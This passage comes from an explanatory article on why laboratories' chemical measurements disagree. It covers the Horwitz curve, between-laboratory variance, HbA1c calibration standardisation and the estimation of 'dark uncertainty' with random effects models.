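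Counting error is also too small to explain the curve. One gram of soil with 1 ppm of lead contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ lead atoms, which gives a counting error of about two millionths of a percent (author's calculation). Instruments detect only a fraction of the atoms, but even a count of 10,000 has an error of just 1%.

Counting error also varies from one replicate to the next, so an analyst who repeats the measurement sees all of it. Thompson (2014) points out in *A new focus for quality in chemical measurement* that if repeatability accounted for all the variation between laboratories, s_R and s_r would be about equal. Since s_R is usually about twice s_r, something else must account for the difference.

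Hall and Selinger published a more elaborate statistical derivation in 1989. According to a short survey of past attempts in Hanley's *Chemical Measurement and Fluctuation Scaling* (2016), it uses the binomial distribution and Zipf's law. Zipf's law is the empirical rule, best known from word counts, that an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank.

A binomial model treats the sample as N units, each of which either is or is not the substance. The measured fraction then has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/N). If N is fixed, this is counting statistics again, with an exponent of 0.5 at low concentrations. The model gives Horwitz's exponent only if N grows by a factor of 25 for each hundredfold drop in concentration (author's own calculation). The number of units of the substance then falls only fourfold, so the relative error doubles.

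Some growth in N is plausible, since analysts can take larger samples for trace work. But growth by a factor of 25 for every hundredfold drop in concentration is another power law, and its exponent also needs explaining. Zipf's law is itself an observed regularity, so deriving the curve from it replaces one unexplained regularity with another. A binomial model also implies that laboratories agree perfectly on a pure substance, where c = 1, and it doesn't explain why one laboratory's results would be consistently high.

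### The heuristic derivation

Albert and Horwitz took a shorter route in 1997. They assumed that a small fractional change in the standard deviation is proportional to the fractional change in concentration:

ds/s = k dc/c

Integrating both sides gives ln s = k ln c + constant, or s = A c^k, which is the form of the Horwitz function. The assumption doesn't determine k, so k, like A, has to be estimated from trial data.

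With k at 0.85, each 1% fall in concentration lowers the standard deviation by about 0.85%, at any concentration. That is what a power law means, so the derivation already contains most of its conclusion in its assumptions. It is useful mainly for isolating the question of why k should be the same at 10% as at 1 ppm. Outside the middle of the range, k changes. In Thompson's modified function, it is 0.5 above 13.8% and 1 below 120 ppb.

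### Instrument noise

Other chemists start from the errors of a single method. Rocke and Lorenzato's 1995 model combines a constant error with a proportional one, much like the single-method formula s² = a² + (bc)² given earlier. American Laboratory's *Statistics in the Laboratory* uses the name "Horwitz curve" for the curve that such a formula produces.

On a log-log plot, however, the slope of the two-part formula rises from 0 at low concentrations to 1 at high ones, while Horwitz's stays at 0.85 over a millionfold range of concentrations or more. The formula's slope equals 0.85 where the proportional error is 2.4 times the constant error, and it stays between 0.75 and 0.95 over only a 2.5-fold range (author's own calculations).

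A collection of methods could still follow the Horwitz function if those designed for lower concentrations had larger proportional errors, say 4% for a method that works at 1% and 16% for one that works at 1 ppm. According to Thompson's 2014 paper, the main errors come from losing some of the substance or introducing contamination while preparing the test solution, and from differences in composition between that solution and the calibration standards. It makes sense that proportional errors would be larger at lower concentrations, because a little contamination matters more when there is less of the substance.

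The rate of increase remains unexplained. Longer procedures alone would not explain it, because independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares. If each step added an error of 2%, a total of 4% would take four steps and 16% would take 64 (author's own calculation).

Some researchers have looked for the Horwitz exponent in the instruments themselves. Hanley measured each of many masses, light intensities and absorbances ten times. *Fluctuation Scaling, the Calibration of Dispersion, and the Detection of Differences* (Holland, Rebmann and colleagues, 2017) reports similar work on the metal thulium with two plasma emission spectrometers in two laboratories. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold drop in the signal or amount, based on their exponents (author's own calculations).

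| Source of error | Exponent of s | Relative error is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Constant noise (theory) | 0 | 100 |
| Analytical balance (Hanley) | 0.17 | 46 |
| Counting (theory) | 0.5 | 10 |
| Fluorescence, stronger signals (Hanley) | 0.554 | 7.8 |
| Horwitz function | 0.8495 | 2.0 |
| Proportional error (theory) | 1 | 1 |
| Plasma spectrometers (Holland and colleagues) | 1.09 | 0.66 |

None of the instruments showed anything close to a doubling. Absorbance did not follow a single power law, and in fluorescence the exponent rose from 0.06 to 0.59 when Hanley raised the detector voltage from 400 to 600 volts.

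Holland and colleagues also cast doubt on the constant part of the two-part formula. Their raw signals followed one power law throughout, and the flat stretch near zero appeared only after they subtracted the background. The subtraction therefore explained the "constant noise" in their data without a separate source of error.

All these experiments measured the repeatability of readings, but a collaborative trial also involves sample preparation, calibration and many other laboratories. The Horwitz exponent could still come from one of these additions, or it could appear only when chemists pool results from many methods. The Brazilian feed tests fit the second possibility, since the curve for each single substance was much steeper than Horwitz's.

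Hanley proposes a statistical origin for the pooled curve. The Poisson distribution has a characteristic exponent of 0.5, and the gamma distribution, a skewed distribution of positive amounts, has an exponent of 1. A compound Poisson-gamma process, which adds up a random number of contributions of random size, can have any exponent between 0.5 and 1. Hanley takes the curve's exponent of 0.85 as strong evidence for such a process, which might arise if a Poisson-distributed number of laboratories sampled a gamma-distributed quantity.

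This is weak evidence, since any exponent between 0.5 and 1 would have fitted equally well. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the suggested mechanism. To reproduce the Horwitz function, the process needs an average of about 8,300 contributions for a pure substance and about 130 at 1 ppm (author's own calculation), but a typical trial has 10 to 20 laboratories whatever the concentration. A year later, Holland and colleagues, who included Hanley, wrote more cautiously that an exponent can rule out a process but cannot prove one.

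### Good enough for the users

Thompson proposes that the curve results from the natural selection of methods, the idea behind his defence of the function as a standard. He postulated this in *A natural history of analytical methods* (1999) and gave the economic reasons in his 2014 paper. Results that are too uncertain lead to expensive mistakes, and results that are more certain than necessary cost too much to obtain, so laboratories replace both kinds of procedure. On this view, Horwitz was indirectly plotting users' requirements when he plotted the precision of established methods.

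The idea explains the constancy over time better than any explanation based on instruments. If legal limits and trading tolerances stay the same while instruments improve, a laboratory can meet the same requirement faster and at lower cost, or measure smaller amounts, but it has no reason to pay for closer agreement. It also explains why the technique makes so little difference, because a grain buyer cares how large the error is, not which instrument produced it.

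The fitness-for-purpose hypothesis does not explain the exponent of the Horwitz curve. Thompson and Fearn (1996), in *What exactly is fitness for purpose in analytical measurement?*, define fitness for purpose as minimal expected loss, balancing the cost of the analysis against the losses that errors cause. In a simplified version, let u be the relative uncertainty, and suppose that an analysis costs A/u² and that errors cost Bu² on average. The total is smallest when u⁴ = A/B. On the Horwitz curve, u doubles with each hundredfold drop in concentration, so A/B would have to rise sixteenfold (author's own calculation). Trace analysis may well cost more relative to the harm its errors do, but the hypothesis does not explain why the factor should be 16 rather than 5 or 100. Thompson acknowledged in 2014 that practical difficulties still made it hard to quantify these principles.

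Selection also depends on users discovering their mistakes. Thompson and Fearn observe that few analysts or users can specify exactly what quality of data a task requires. They may not need to, if discovering bad decisions makes them switch methods. An exporter whose shipment fails a second test at the border learns of the error quickly. Someone who drinks slightly contaminated milk probably never does, and it is hard to see how that error could lead anyone to change the method.

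The volcanic glass study, in which the elements of a single material followed the Horwitz curve, is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, but for a different reason. Laser instruments of this type usually measure many elements in one session, so geochemists are unlikely to have tuned the precision for each element separately to what its users needed. Something in the measurement itself seems to have produced the trend, although a single material is weak evidence.

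Even if methods have adapted to users' needs, laboratories may not run them well enough to meet those needs. Thompson reports that in 15 recent rounds of the FAPAS food scheme, 78 of 1,529 results differed from the assigned value by more than five times the scheme's standard deviation. Practically none would have differed by that much if the laboratories had met the scheme's criterion. He blames departures from sound procedures, often through human error. The hypothesis therefore concerns the precision a method can deliver, which may be better than what a customer gets.

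### A physical limit or a chosen standard

Laboratories in some fields agree much more closely than the curve predicts. Thompson says routine analysis seldom needs a relative uncertainty below 1%, but names precious metal production as an exception. The Horwitz function predicts 2% even for a pure substance. Laboratories in mycotoxin trials also did much better than the original function predicts. Thompson commented in 2000 that laboratories could agree more closely "when they needed to".

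These cases count heavily against a physical limit. They also show that no single curve can represent what every user needs, though Thompson's 1999 paper limited its claim about users' needs to "appropriate sectors" of analytical chemistry. The cases support the behavioural explanation only if there is evidence that users needed better agreement, apart from the fact that they got it. Otherwise, no result could contradict the explanation. Such evidence exists for precious metals, since a 1% error on gold worth $10 million is $100,000. It also exists for mycotoxins, since a method as imprecise as the original function predicts at 1 ppb would be nearly useless.

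A more direct test would compare measurements of the same substance at the same concentration in two trades, one of which loses far more money when a measurement is wrong. If the curve reflects a physical limit, laboratories should disagree equally in both trades, but if it reflects a chosen standard, they should agree more closely in the trade that loses more from errors. The materials would have to be about equally hard to analyse, or the comparison would mean little.

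When regulators tighten a requirement, they create another test of these explanations. If disagreement then falls within a few years, with the same instruments, laboratories had been choosing to accept the earlier level. The fall in disagreement over mycotoxin measurements looks a little like this, but methods were changing too. Roughly the reverse happened between the 1920s and the 1990s, when instruments improved without new requirements and disagreement did not fall. This rules out a limit set by the instruments of the day, but not one set by how consistently people carry out written instructions, since that consistency might have changed just as little.

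If laboratories drop procedures for being needlessly accurate, the literature should also contain abandoned procedures that were more precise than their replacements.

Trials from before 1980 are more useful for testing these explanations than recent data, because the curve has since become a target. Assessors reject methods with a high HorRat, and proficiency schemes that score with the function publish their criteria before the test, so method developers and laboratories now have a reason to conform. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry brief, early FAPAS results followed s = 0.023 c^0.826, with almost the same exponent as the 0.824 fitted to collaborative trials. The trend may hold even when laboratories choose their own methods, or the laboratories may already have been working towards it.

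Current evidence suggests that the level of disagreement is more a choice than a limit, but no proposal since 2004 has explained why the exponent should be 0.85. Hanley wrote in 2016 that the curve had never been satisfactorily explained.

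## How much shared methods and calibration improve agreement

If the usual level of disagreement is largely a choice, laboratories should be able to reduce it. The two obvious ways are for all of them to use the same method or to calibrate against the same standard. How much either can help depends on how much of the disagreement is between laboratories rather than within them.

### Within and between laboratories

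The ratio s_R/s_r measures this split. Thompson and Wood found that it is usually close to 2 in food trials, so the laboratory effect accounts for about three quarters of the variance. The mean ratio in an earlier survey of trials up to 1990 was 2.05.

The table shows what different improvements would do to an s_R that starts at 1, with a ratio of 2 (author's own calculations).

| Improvement | New s_R |
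|---|---|
| Every laboratory halves its own scatter | 0.90 |
| Laboratory effects shrink by half | 0.66 |
| Laboratory effects disappear | 0.50 |

Steadier instruments and more replicates therefore do little to reduce disagreement. A remedy has to reduce the offsets between laboratories, and even eliminating them would only halve the disagreement.

Some trials had much higher ratios. Thompson and Wood checked whether chance could explain them by simulating trials with 11 laboratories and a true ratio of 2. Single simulated ratios had a long upper tail, but averages over six materials, the typical number in a real trial, were only slightly skewed, much less than the real averages. Differences between trials made up 40% of the variance in the log-transformed ratios, so the ratio depends on what the laboratories are measuring and how.

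Trace elements and individual fatty acids in oils accounted for most of the tail. The ratio for trace elements was about 3.7. For fatty acids, s_r was 0.45 times and s_R 1.16 times the level for other analyses, which makes the ratio about 5 and the laboratory effect about 96% of the variance (author's own calculations). The fatty acid laboratories disagreed only slightly more than usual, and their ratio was high mainly because each one repeated its own results so well. With crude fibre, by contrast, the procedure depends so much on manual skill that an analyst's own replicates scatter widely, which pushes the ratio down towards 1 without improving anyone's results.

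Chemists want a dependable ratio of s_R to s_r because a laboratory can measure its own s_r in a few days but needs a collaborative trial to learn s_R. Thompson and Wood consider it safe to estimate s_R by doubling s_r for most food analyses, though not for trace elements or the constituents of oils and fats. They also note that a European Union regulation on lead, cadmium, mercury and other contaminants assumes a ratio of 1.5. If a laboratory used 1.5 to estimate s_R for a trace element whose true ratio is 3.7, its estimate would be about 60% too low (author's own calculation). There are too few trials outside food to say what the ratio usually is.

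### Youden's two-sample plot

In 1959, W. J. Youden of the US National Bureau of Standards published a simple graph that shows the offset of each laboratory, whereas a ratio summarises the whole trial. Each laboratory measures each of two similar samples once, and the organiser plots one point per laboratory, with the first result on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. Lines through the two medians divide the graph into quadrants. According to NILU's *Youden plots*, purely random errors would scatter the points evenly over all four. A laboratory effect moves both of a laboratory's results in the same direction, so its point lands in the upper right or lower left quadrant, and the points stretch along the 45-degree diagonal.

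The ratio s_R/s_r determines how elongated the cloud of points is. If the ratio is 2 and each laboratory has the same offset on both samples, the two results have a correlation of 0.75. About 77% of laboratories are then high on both samples or low on both (the upper right and lower left quadrants), compared with 50% if errors were random, and the cloud is about 2.6 times as long as it is wide (author's own calculations).

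NIST's *Youden PT Analysis Supplement for OWM PT Reports* (2023) also splits each laboratory's error into two parts, using a right triangle formed by the laboratory's point, the centre and the diagonal. If a laboratory is d₁ above the centre on the first sample and d₂ above it on the second, its systematic part is (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and its random part is |d₁ − d₂|/√2. The samples may also be two portions of the same material, as in the soil example. Laboratory C was 1.05 mg/kg above the average result for the first portion and 0.95 mg/kg above the average for the second. Its systematic part is therefore 1.41 mg/kg and its random part 0.07 mg/kg (author's own calculations), so nearly all of its error is systematic, which the analyst in laboratory C could not see.

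The plot does not account for stated uncertainties, as NIST warns, so a point far from the centre may belong to a laboratory that reported a large uncertainty. It also cannot show why a laboratory's results are high. The cause may be a badly prepared standard, which the laboratory could replace, or a method that gives high results for everyone who uses it.

### One method or free choice

If methods have their own biases, laboratories that choose their own methods should disagree more than laboratories that all follow the same one. Early results from the FAPAS food scheme supported this. The function fitted to them, s = 0.023 c^0.826, lies above both the Horwitz function and the later fit to collaborative trials (author's calculations from the three equations).

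| Concentration | Horwitz function | Trials, 1997 fit | Early FAPAS tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| 1 ppm | 16% | 19% | 25% |

The Royal Society of Chemistry brief attributes the gap to variation in method. The FAPAS values are about 36% above the 1997 fit at both concentrations, so if the brief is right, free choice of method would have added about 85% to the variance (author's own calculation).

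Thompson's larger comparison, *The comparison between reproducibility standard deviations from collaborative trials and proficiency tests*, gave a different answer. It used all 907 suitable FAPAS proficiency tests from 2014. At least 27 laboratories took part in each, and the median was 41. Thompson divided the standard deviation from each test by the value that the Horwitz function predicts for a collaborative trial at that concentration. A result above 1 means that the laboratories disagreed more than in a typical trial. He used predicted values because pairing each test with an actual trial of the same substance in the same food would have been a lot of work, and most of the pairs would have been inconclusive because the trials were small.

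At concentrations between 0.1 ppm and 10%, the median ratio to the benchmark was 1.01. Below 0.1 ppm, where Thompson used a constant benchmark of 22%, it was 1.16, equivalent to a relative standard deviation of 25.5%. On average, letting laboratories choose their own methods made almost no difference in the higher range and a modest difference in the lower one. Thompson had expected a larger effect.

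Agreement varied widely around these averages. Individual values in the main range had a standard deviation of 0.53, so laboratories agreed twice as well as the benchmark in some tests and much worse in others. Below 0.1 ppm, laboratories measuring trace elements agreed substantially better than the benchmark, while those measuring fusarium toxins (from moulds that grow on cereals) agreed less well. A prescribed method might still help a great deal for a particular substance.

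The comparison also depends on the benchmark. The food trials of the 1990s showed more disagreement than the Horwitz function predicts. If those trials are the benchmark, laboratories that chose their own methods would appear to agree better than those that followed a shared one. This may be because many analysts in a trial are using a procedure that is new to them, whereas in a proficiency test they can use the one they run every week. A shared method removes differences between methods, but it may add mistakes by analysts still learning it.

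### Calibration and the matrix

Most instruments produce a signal that the analyst must convert to a concentration. To do this, the analyst measures standards of known concentration and draws a calibration curve that relates signal to concentration. An error in the curve affects every result calculated from it.

One such error, matrix mismatch, can occur even with perfect standards. The matrix is everything in a sample other than the substance being measured. If the standards are clean solutions and the samples are spinach or liver, the matrix may weaken or strengthen the signal, and the calibration curve no longer applies. Uhlig, Colson and colleagues (2023) write in *Matrix mismatch and its estimation in single-lab studies* that this mismatch often causes a large part of the variation between laboratories. In their hypothetical example, a matrix suppresses the signal so much that an analyst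 using a curve from clean standards reports 52.7 ng/ml when the true concentration is 100 ng/ml.

If every laboratory made that error equally, they would agree with one another and all be wrong by almost half. Disagreement arises when the matrix affects each laboratory's calibration differently. Uhlig and colleagues separate the two effects with a model for the result y of laboratory j on matrix i in replicate k:

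y_ijk = μ_i + a_j + b_ij + e_ijk

Here μ_i is the average of all laboratories for that matrix, including any error they share. The term a_j is the laboratory's steady offset, b_ij is its additional offset on that matrix only, and e_ijk is repeatability error.

In a simulation, ten laboratories each measured a known added amount in three matrices. Laboratory 2 recovered 113% of it from the first matrix and only 78% from the third, although its duplicates never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points. Across all ten laboratories, the steady offsets have a standard deviation of 5.3 points and the matrix-specific ones 7.6, so about two thirds of the variance between laboratories depends on the matrix (author's own calculations). Even if each laboratory subtracted its exact average offset, the standard deviation between laboratories would fall by only 18%.

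The data are simulated, so those proportions don't show how large the effect usually is, but they illustrate why one reference material may not be enough to make laboratories agree. A standard collaborative trial usually has only one matrix, at several concentrations, so it cannot separate a_j from b_ij. Because s_R includes both, the organiser cannot tell whether each laboratory would have the same offset on a different food.

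### Glycated haemoglobin

The best-documented attempt to fix calibration across a whole field involves HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes. The test measures the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the previous months. In 1993 a nine-year American study, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, showed that the risk of complications is closely related to HbA1c. Doctors could use the trial's results to set treatment targets only if their own laboratories produced results comparable to the trial's, and at the time many did not.

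Weykamp, Penders and colleagues (1995), in *Standardization of glycohemoglobin results and reference values in whole-blood*, tested shared calibration by sending two blood samples and two freeze-dried calibrators to 103 laboratories, which used 20 different methods. With two calibrators, a laboratory can correct both a constant error and a proportional one. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory measures calibrators with true values of 5.0% and 10.0% as 6.0% and 11.5%. If it measures a patient's sample as 8.2%, which is two fifths of the way from 6.0% to 11.5%, the corrected result is two fifths of the way from 5.0% to 10.0%, or 7.0%.

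The calibrators cut the relative standard deviation across all laboratories from 16% to 9% on the low-HbA1c sample and from 11% to 6% on the high-HbA1c sample. The variance fell by about 70% for both samples (author's own calculation), close to the three quarters of variance that the laboratory effect contributes in a typical food trial. The laboratories did not change their instruments or methods. In a second experiment, 47 of the laboratories each chose and tested ten healthy volunteers. After calibration, the overall average HbA1c was 5.0%, the same as the value from the American study's reference method.

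The remedy did not work for every instrument. Two analysers from one manufacturer gave deviating results in both experiments. NGSP, originally the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, began in 1996 to align US laboratories with the 1993 study. Its *Background* describes a similar problem with a "universal calibrator" that researchers had tried earlier, which worked with some methods and failed with others. Matrix mismatch can affect calibrators too. Processing blood into a stable calibrator can change how an instrument responds to it, so a correction based on the calibrator may be wrong for a patient's fresh blood.

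NGSP therefore made manufacturers responsible for calibration. A small network of reference laboratories keeps its results aligned with the method from the 1993 study. Manufacturers compare their instruments' results on fresh blood with the network's, adjust their calibrators to match, and apply for certification. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) then tests ordinary laboratories with fresh blood to check whether their results are still aligned with the network's.

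*College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) gives the results of those tests since 2010, and NGSP (2025) gives figures for its own network. The table lists both with the results of the 1995 experiment. Different laboratories took part in each, so the comparison over time is approximate.

| Laboratories | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 103 laboratories, own calibration (1995) | 11–16% |
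| The same laboratories, shared calibrators | 6–9% |
| About 2,600 laboratories, any method (2010) | 3.5–4.2% |
| About 2,500 laboratories, any method (mid-2026) | 2.5–2.7% |
| 24 laboratories with NGSP's Level 1 certification | 1.7% |
| NGSP reference laboratories (May 2025) | 0.8–1.1% |

Disagreement has thus fallen to between a quarter and a sixth of its level before the programme. To agree, the laboratories needed only a common reference point and a reliable way to transfer it, even if the reference method was not strictly correct. NGSP adopted the 1993 study's method as an interim reference while chemists worked on a purer definition of HbA1c. An international network now has its own reference method, and an equation that has been stable for more than twenty years converts between the two scales.

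Insulin has no certified reference method, and the College of American Pathologists' *2026 ABGIC A Accuracy Based Glucose Insulin and C Peptide* (2026) puts the relative standard deviation between methods at about 16%. That is as high as the worst figure for HbA1c before shared calibration.

The 2026 HbA1c survey also shows how much more closely laboratories would agree if they all used a single method. Rohlfing lists the average and spread for each of 25 instrument types, so the total variance can be split into differences between types and differences between laboratories that use the same type (author's own calculation). On a sample with an HbA1c of 8.0%, each accounts for about half of the variance. If all the types had the same average on this sample, the overall relative standard deviation would fall from 2.7% to 1.9%. On a sample at 5.8%, differences between types account for only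 about 37% of the variance. Instrument types still differ after thirty years of standardisation, and laboratories that use the same type disagree partly because they use different batches of reagents.

Laboratories that use the same instrument can agree closely and still be wrong. On the sample with the highest HbA1c, results from the 205 laboratories with the Tosoh G8 analyser had a relative standard deviation of only 1.4%, but they averaged 10.18% when the reference value was 9.71%. At NGSP's 2025 meeting, committee members described a more serious case in Britain, where another type of analyser began to read high. Doctors diagnosed diabetes in people who did not have it, and the corrections were expensive. Comparing laboratories that used that analyser would not have revealed the fault.

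European results are similar. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* describes the first EurA1c trial, which covered 2,166 laboratories in 17 countries. Overall bias was low, but laboratories' results still differed, and some countries and methods did better than others.

### Accreditation and practice

HbA1c tests gained shared calibration, and the College of American Pathologists also changed how it graded laboratories. At first it compared each laboratory only with others that used the same method, so a whole group could be wrong and still pass. In 2007 it began grading against NGSP's reference values, with errors of up to 15% accepted, and 99% of laboratories passed. It then tightened the limit almost every year, to 8% in 2010 and 6% in 2014.

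Averaged over each year's samples, the relative standard deviation was 3.9% in 2010, 3.6% in 2014, 2.5% in 2022 and 2.7% so far in 2026 (author's calculations from Rohlfing's table). Most of the improvement therefore came after the limit reached 6%. This timing makes sense because, with no average bias and a spread of 3.6%, about one result in ten would miss a 6% limit. Laboratories therefore had a reason to abandon poor instruments, and manufacturers to improve them. At a spread of 2.5%, fewer than one in fifty would miss the limit, so there is much less pressure to improve.

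Disagreement fell after an organiser demanded better agreement, whereas food laboratories, which faced no such demand, disagreed about as much after seventy years of better instruments as they had at the start. This is some evidence, which the food trials could not supply, that demanding better agreement helps to produce it. But the demand may not have caused the fall, because manufacturers were bringing out new analysers in the same years, and no comparison group had the new analysers without the tighter limit.

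The FAPAS results also suggest that laboratories that take tests regularly improve. At 1 ppm, the early function gives a relative standard deviation of 25%, while a typical 2014 result would be about 16%, roughly the Horwitz value. But the mix of foods and substances changed between the two sets of data, and laboratories that did badly may have left the scheme. Neither set follows the same laboratories over time, which is needed to tell whether practice itself helps.

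The effect of accreditation is even harder to isolate. FAPAS asks participants whether the method they used was accredited. In *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test*, Thompson, Mathieson and colleagues (2009) used the answers to divide results from 2006 into accredited and unaccredited groups, for 50 randomly chosen combinations of substance and material. This comparison can show whether the groups perform differently, but not whether accreditation is the reason. Laboratories decide which methods to have accredited and may well choose the ones they already run best. The unaccredited group is not typical either, since its members cared enough about their results to join a proficiency scheme.

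The error limit for HbA1c tests is now stricter for accreditation than under US law. US regulators proposed in 2019 to accept errors of up to 10%. In almost all of the 107 comments they received, respondents objected that this was too loose. The regulators settled on 8% from January 2025 because they were concerned that tighter criteria would limit access to testing. The College of American Pathologists still holds the laboratories it accredits to 6%, and the spread in results between laboratories has not grown since the legal limit changed. David Sacks, who chairs NGSP's steering committee, suggested in 2025 that it may be impossible to reduce that spread further. Reference laboratories agree more closely, but they control their conditions far more tightly than a hospital does.

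## Disagreement larger than stated uncertainties: definition and estimation

Shared methods and calibration reduce disagreement but rarely remove it, so users need to know how much remains. They should be able to judge this from each laboratory's stated uncertainty, but in many fields results differ by more than those uncertainties allow. Thompson and Ellison (2011) named this excess "dark uncertainty" in their paper of the same title.

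Dark uncertainty is a standard deviation, usually written τ (tau). Its square is the variance between the laboratories' results minus the variance that their stated uncertainties predict. In the soil example, with stated uncertainties of 0.3 mg/kg, τ² is 0.613 − 0.090 = 0.523, so τ is 0.72 mg/kg (author's calculation).

This is close to the s_L of 0.77 found earlier, but the organiser gets s_L by subtracting only the repeatability variance, and τ by subtracting all the variance implied by the laboratories' stated uncertainties, which may include uncertainty about calibration or purity. If each laboratory had stated an uncertainty of 0.8 mg/kg, τ would be zero and s_L would still be 0.77. The laboratories would disagree as much as before, but their customers would have known to expect it.

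### Repeatability, known bias and mistakes

Repeatability is the easiest part of the uncertainty to measure. A laboratory can measure it from replicates without knowing what causes the scatter (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026, *Titanic overconfidence*). Repeatability is therefore an unlikely source of dark uncertainty, at least over the period the replicates cover.

A bias is dark only until someone discovers it, because a laboratory that knows its results run 5% low can correct them and include the uncertainty of the correction in its budget. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) lists several cases from measurements of G, the constant that sets the strength of gravity. A team in China published 6.6699 in 1999, with a stated uncertainty of 0.0007 (both in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). It had not corrected for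 the uneven density of its heavy masses or for the gravity of the air they displaced. With both corrections, the team's 2005 value was 6.6723, which differed from the 1999 value by more than three times the uncertainty originally stated.

A mistake differs from both because the procedure was right and someone failed to follow it. Another team measuring G accidentally applied its density correction twice, and published an erratum in 2014. No uncertainty budget should include an allowance for that kind of mistake. But until someone finds a mistake, it adds to the spread between laboratories like any other error, so an estimate of τ will include it. Only an investigation can separate mistakes from other errors.

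### Why one laboratory cannot see it

The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012), a brief drafted by Thompson and Ellison, gives the example of an analyst measuring a pesticide in food. The analyst extracts the pesticide with a solvent and compares the extract's signal with that of a standard solution. The analyst then calculates the result from the mass of the sample, the volume of the extract, the concentration of the standard and the ratio of the two signals. Together these contribute a relative uncertainty of 1.5–2%. Adding the scatter of replicates might bring it to 10%.

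The formula has no term for pesticide that the solvent leaves behind, or that evaporates or breaks down in light. If the solvent always leaves a quarter of the pesticide in the food, every replicate will be 25% low and the replicates will still agree. A second laboratory, with a different solvent or a longer extraction, may lose only a tenth. Both laboratories can then tell from the difference between their results that at least one uncertainty budget is missing something. The Analytical Methods Committee explains that hidden conditions vary more or less at random between laboratories, so the spread of their results includes effects nobody has identified.

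However, a comparison does not identify the cause of a disagreement. Dixson and colleagues describe two electron microscopes that measure the width of the same line on a silicon chip. If the beams have different tilts and the operators have not allowed for tilt, the widths will differ, but the operators cannot tell from the difference alone that tilt is the cause. Manufacturers often deal with such differences by adding an offset to each instrument's results so that the instruments agree. Adding the same constant to every offset would preserve the agreement, so the agreement does not show that the widths are right.

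### Checking whether results are consistent

Suppose five laboratories measure the same material and report 10.1, 10.6, 9.7, 10.9 and 10.2 mg/kg, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.1 mg/kg. These results are invented, and the author calculated all figures derived from them.

Cochran's Q, the usual chi-squared statistic for such data, compares the spread of the results with their stated uncertainties:

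Q = Σ (x_j − x̄)² / u_j²

Here x_j is laboratory j's result, u_j is its stated uncertainty and x̄ is the average of the results, weighted by 1/u_j². In the example the uncertainties are equal, so x̄ is the ordinary average, 10.3. The results lie 2, 3, 6, 6 and 1 stated uncertainties away from x̄. Q is the sum of the squares of these numbers, 4 + 9 + 36 + 36 + 1 = 86.

If the stated uncertainties were complete and the errors independent and normal, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of laboratories. With five laboratories, Q would average 4 and exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time, so a value of 86 would be practically impossible by chance.

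The Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge, puts Q on a more convenient scale. It is the square root of Q/(n − 1) and should be close to 1 if the laboratories' stated uncertainties are accurate. Here it is √(86/4), or 4.6, so the results are 4.6 times as scattered as those uncertainties imply.

To check a single pair of results, metrologists use the E_n score:

E_n = (x_i − x_j) / √(U_i² + U_j²)

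U is the expanded uncertainty, normally twice the stated standard uncertainty. Two results agree if E_n is between −1 and 1. The absolute value of E_n is 0.35 for 10.1 and 10.2, and 4.2 for 9.7 and 10.9. Nine of the ten possible pairs fail. An organiser can also score one laboratory against a reference value by dividing its degree of equivalence by the expanded uncertainty of that difference. For two results, Q is four times the square of E_n, so the two checks are nearly the same test.

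A laboratory can pass any of these checks by stating a large uncertainty, because they test whether it described its accuracy honestly, not whether its results were accurate.

### The random effects model

Once a check fails, the organiser needs an estimate of how much uncertainty is missing. The standard approach is a random effects model:

x_j = μ + λ_j + ε_j

The true value of the measurand is μ. The error ε_j is the part of laboratory j's error that its stated uncertainty covers, and ε_j has standard deviation u_j. The laboratory effect λ_j is an additional offset that the laboratory did not allow for. The model treats these offsets as random draws from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ.

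Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues (2020) explain in *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* that the stated uncertainties make it possible to separate λ_j from ε_j, even though each laboratory reports only one result. The stated uncertainties indicate how large the ε_j should be, and any further spread must come from the λ_j.

The most widely used estimate of τ comes from a 1986 paper on clinical trials by DerSimonian and Laird. They worked out what Q would be on average for a given τ, set this equal to the observed Q and solved for τ:

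τ² = (Q − (n − 1)) / (Σw_j − Σw_j²/Σw_j), with w_j = 1/u_j²

If the answer is negative, the analyst sets τ to zero. In the example every w_j is 100, so the denominator is 500 − 100 = 400. The numerator is 86 − 4 = 82, which gives τ² = 0.205 and τ = 0.45 mg/kg, more than four times the stated uncertainty. When all the stated uncertainties are equal, as here, the formula reduces to the variance of the results minus the stated variance, 0.215 − 0.010.

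The best estimate of μ is then a weighted average with weights 1/(τ² + u_j²). In the example it is still 10.3, but its standard uncertainty rises from 0.1/√5, or 0.045, to √(0.215/5), or 0.21. For a customer who has only one of the five results, the standard uncertainty is √(τ² + u²), or 0.46, compared with the 0.1 that the laboratory stated.

When the stated uncertainties differ, the model also changes the weights. In a key comparison of PCB 28, an industrial pollutant, in sediment, six national institutes reported values from 31.9 to 35.8 ng/g, with stated uncertainties from 0.29 to 1.03 ng/g. Weights based only on the stated uncertainties would give the US institute, NIST, 40% of the total and the European Commission's institute 3%. Under the random effects model, these shares become 18% and 14% (author's own calculations). The dark uncertainty, about 1.7 ng/g, is larger than any of the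 stated uncertainties, so the differences between them have little effect on the weights.

The NIST Consensus Builder is a free website that fits the model to the results a user enters. It offers three methods: the DerSimonian-Laird estimate, a Bayesian version that starts from a broad prior distribution for τ, and the linear pool, an older method that treats each laboratory's result as an expert opinion and averages the probability distributions. For PCB 28, all three give 33.6 ng/g, with standard uncertainties of 0.77, 0.79 and 1.55 ng/g respectively. Koepke and colleagues warn that it would be "statistical malpractice" to try all three and keep the most pleasing answer.

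### What to do with inconsistent results

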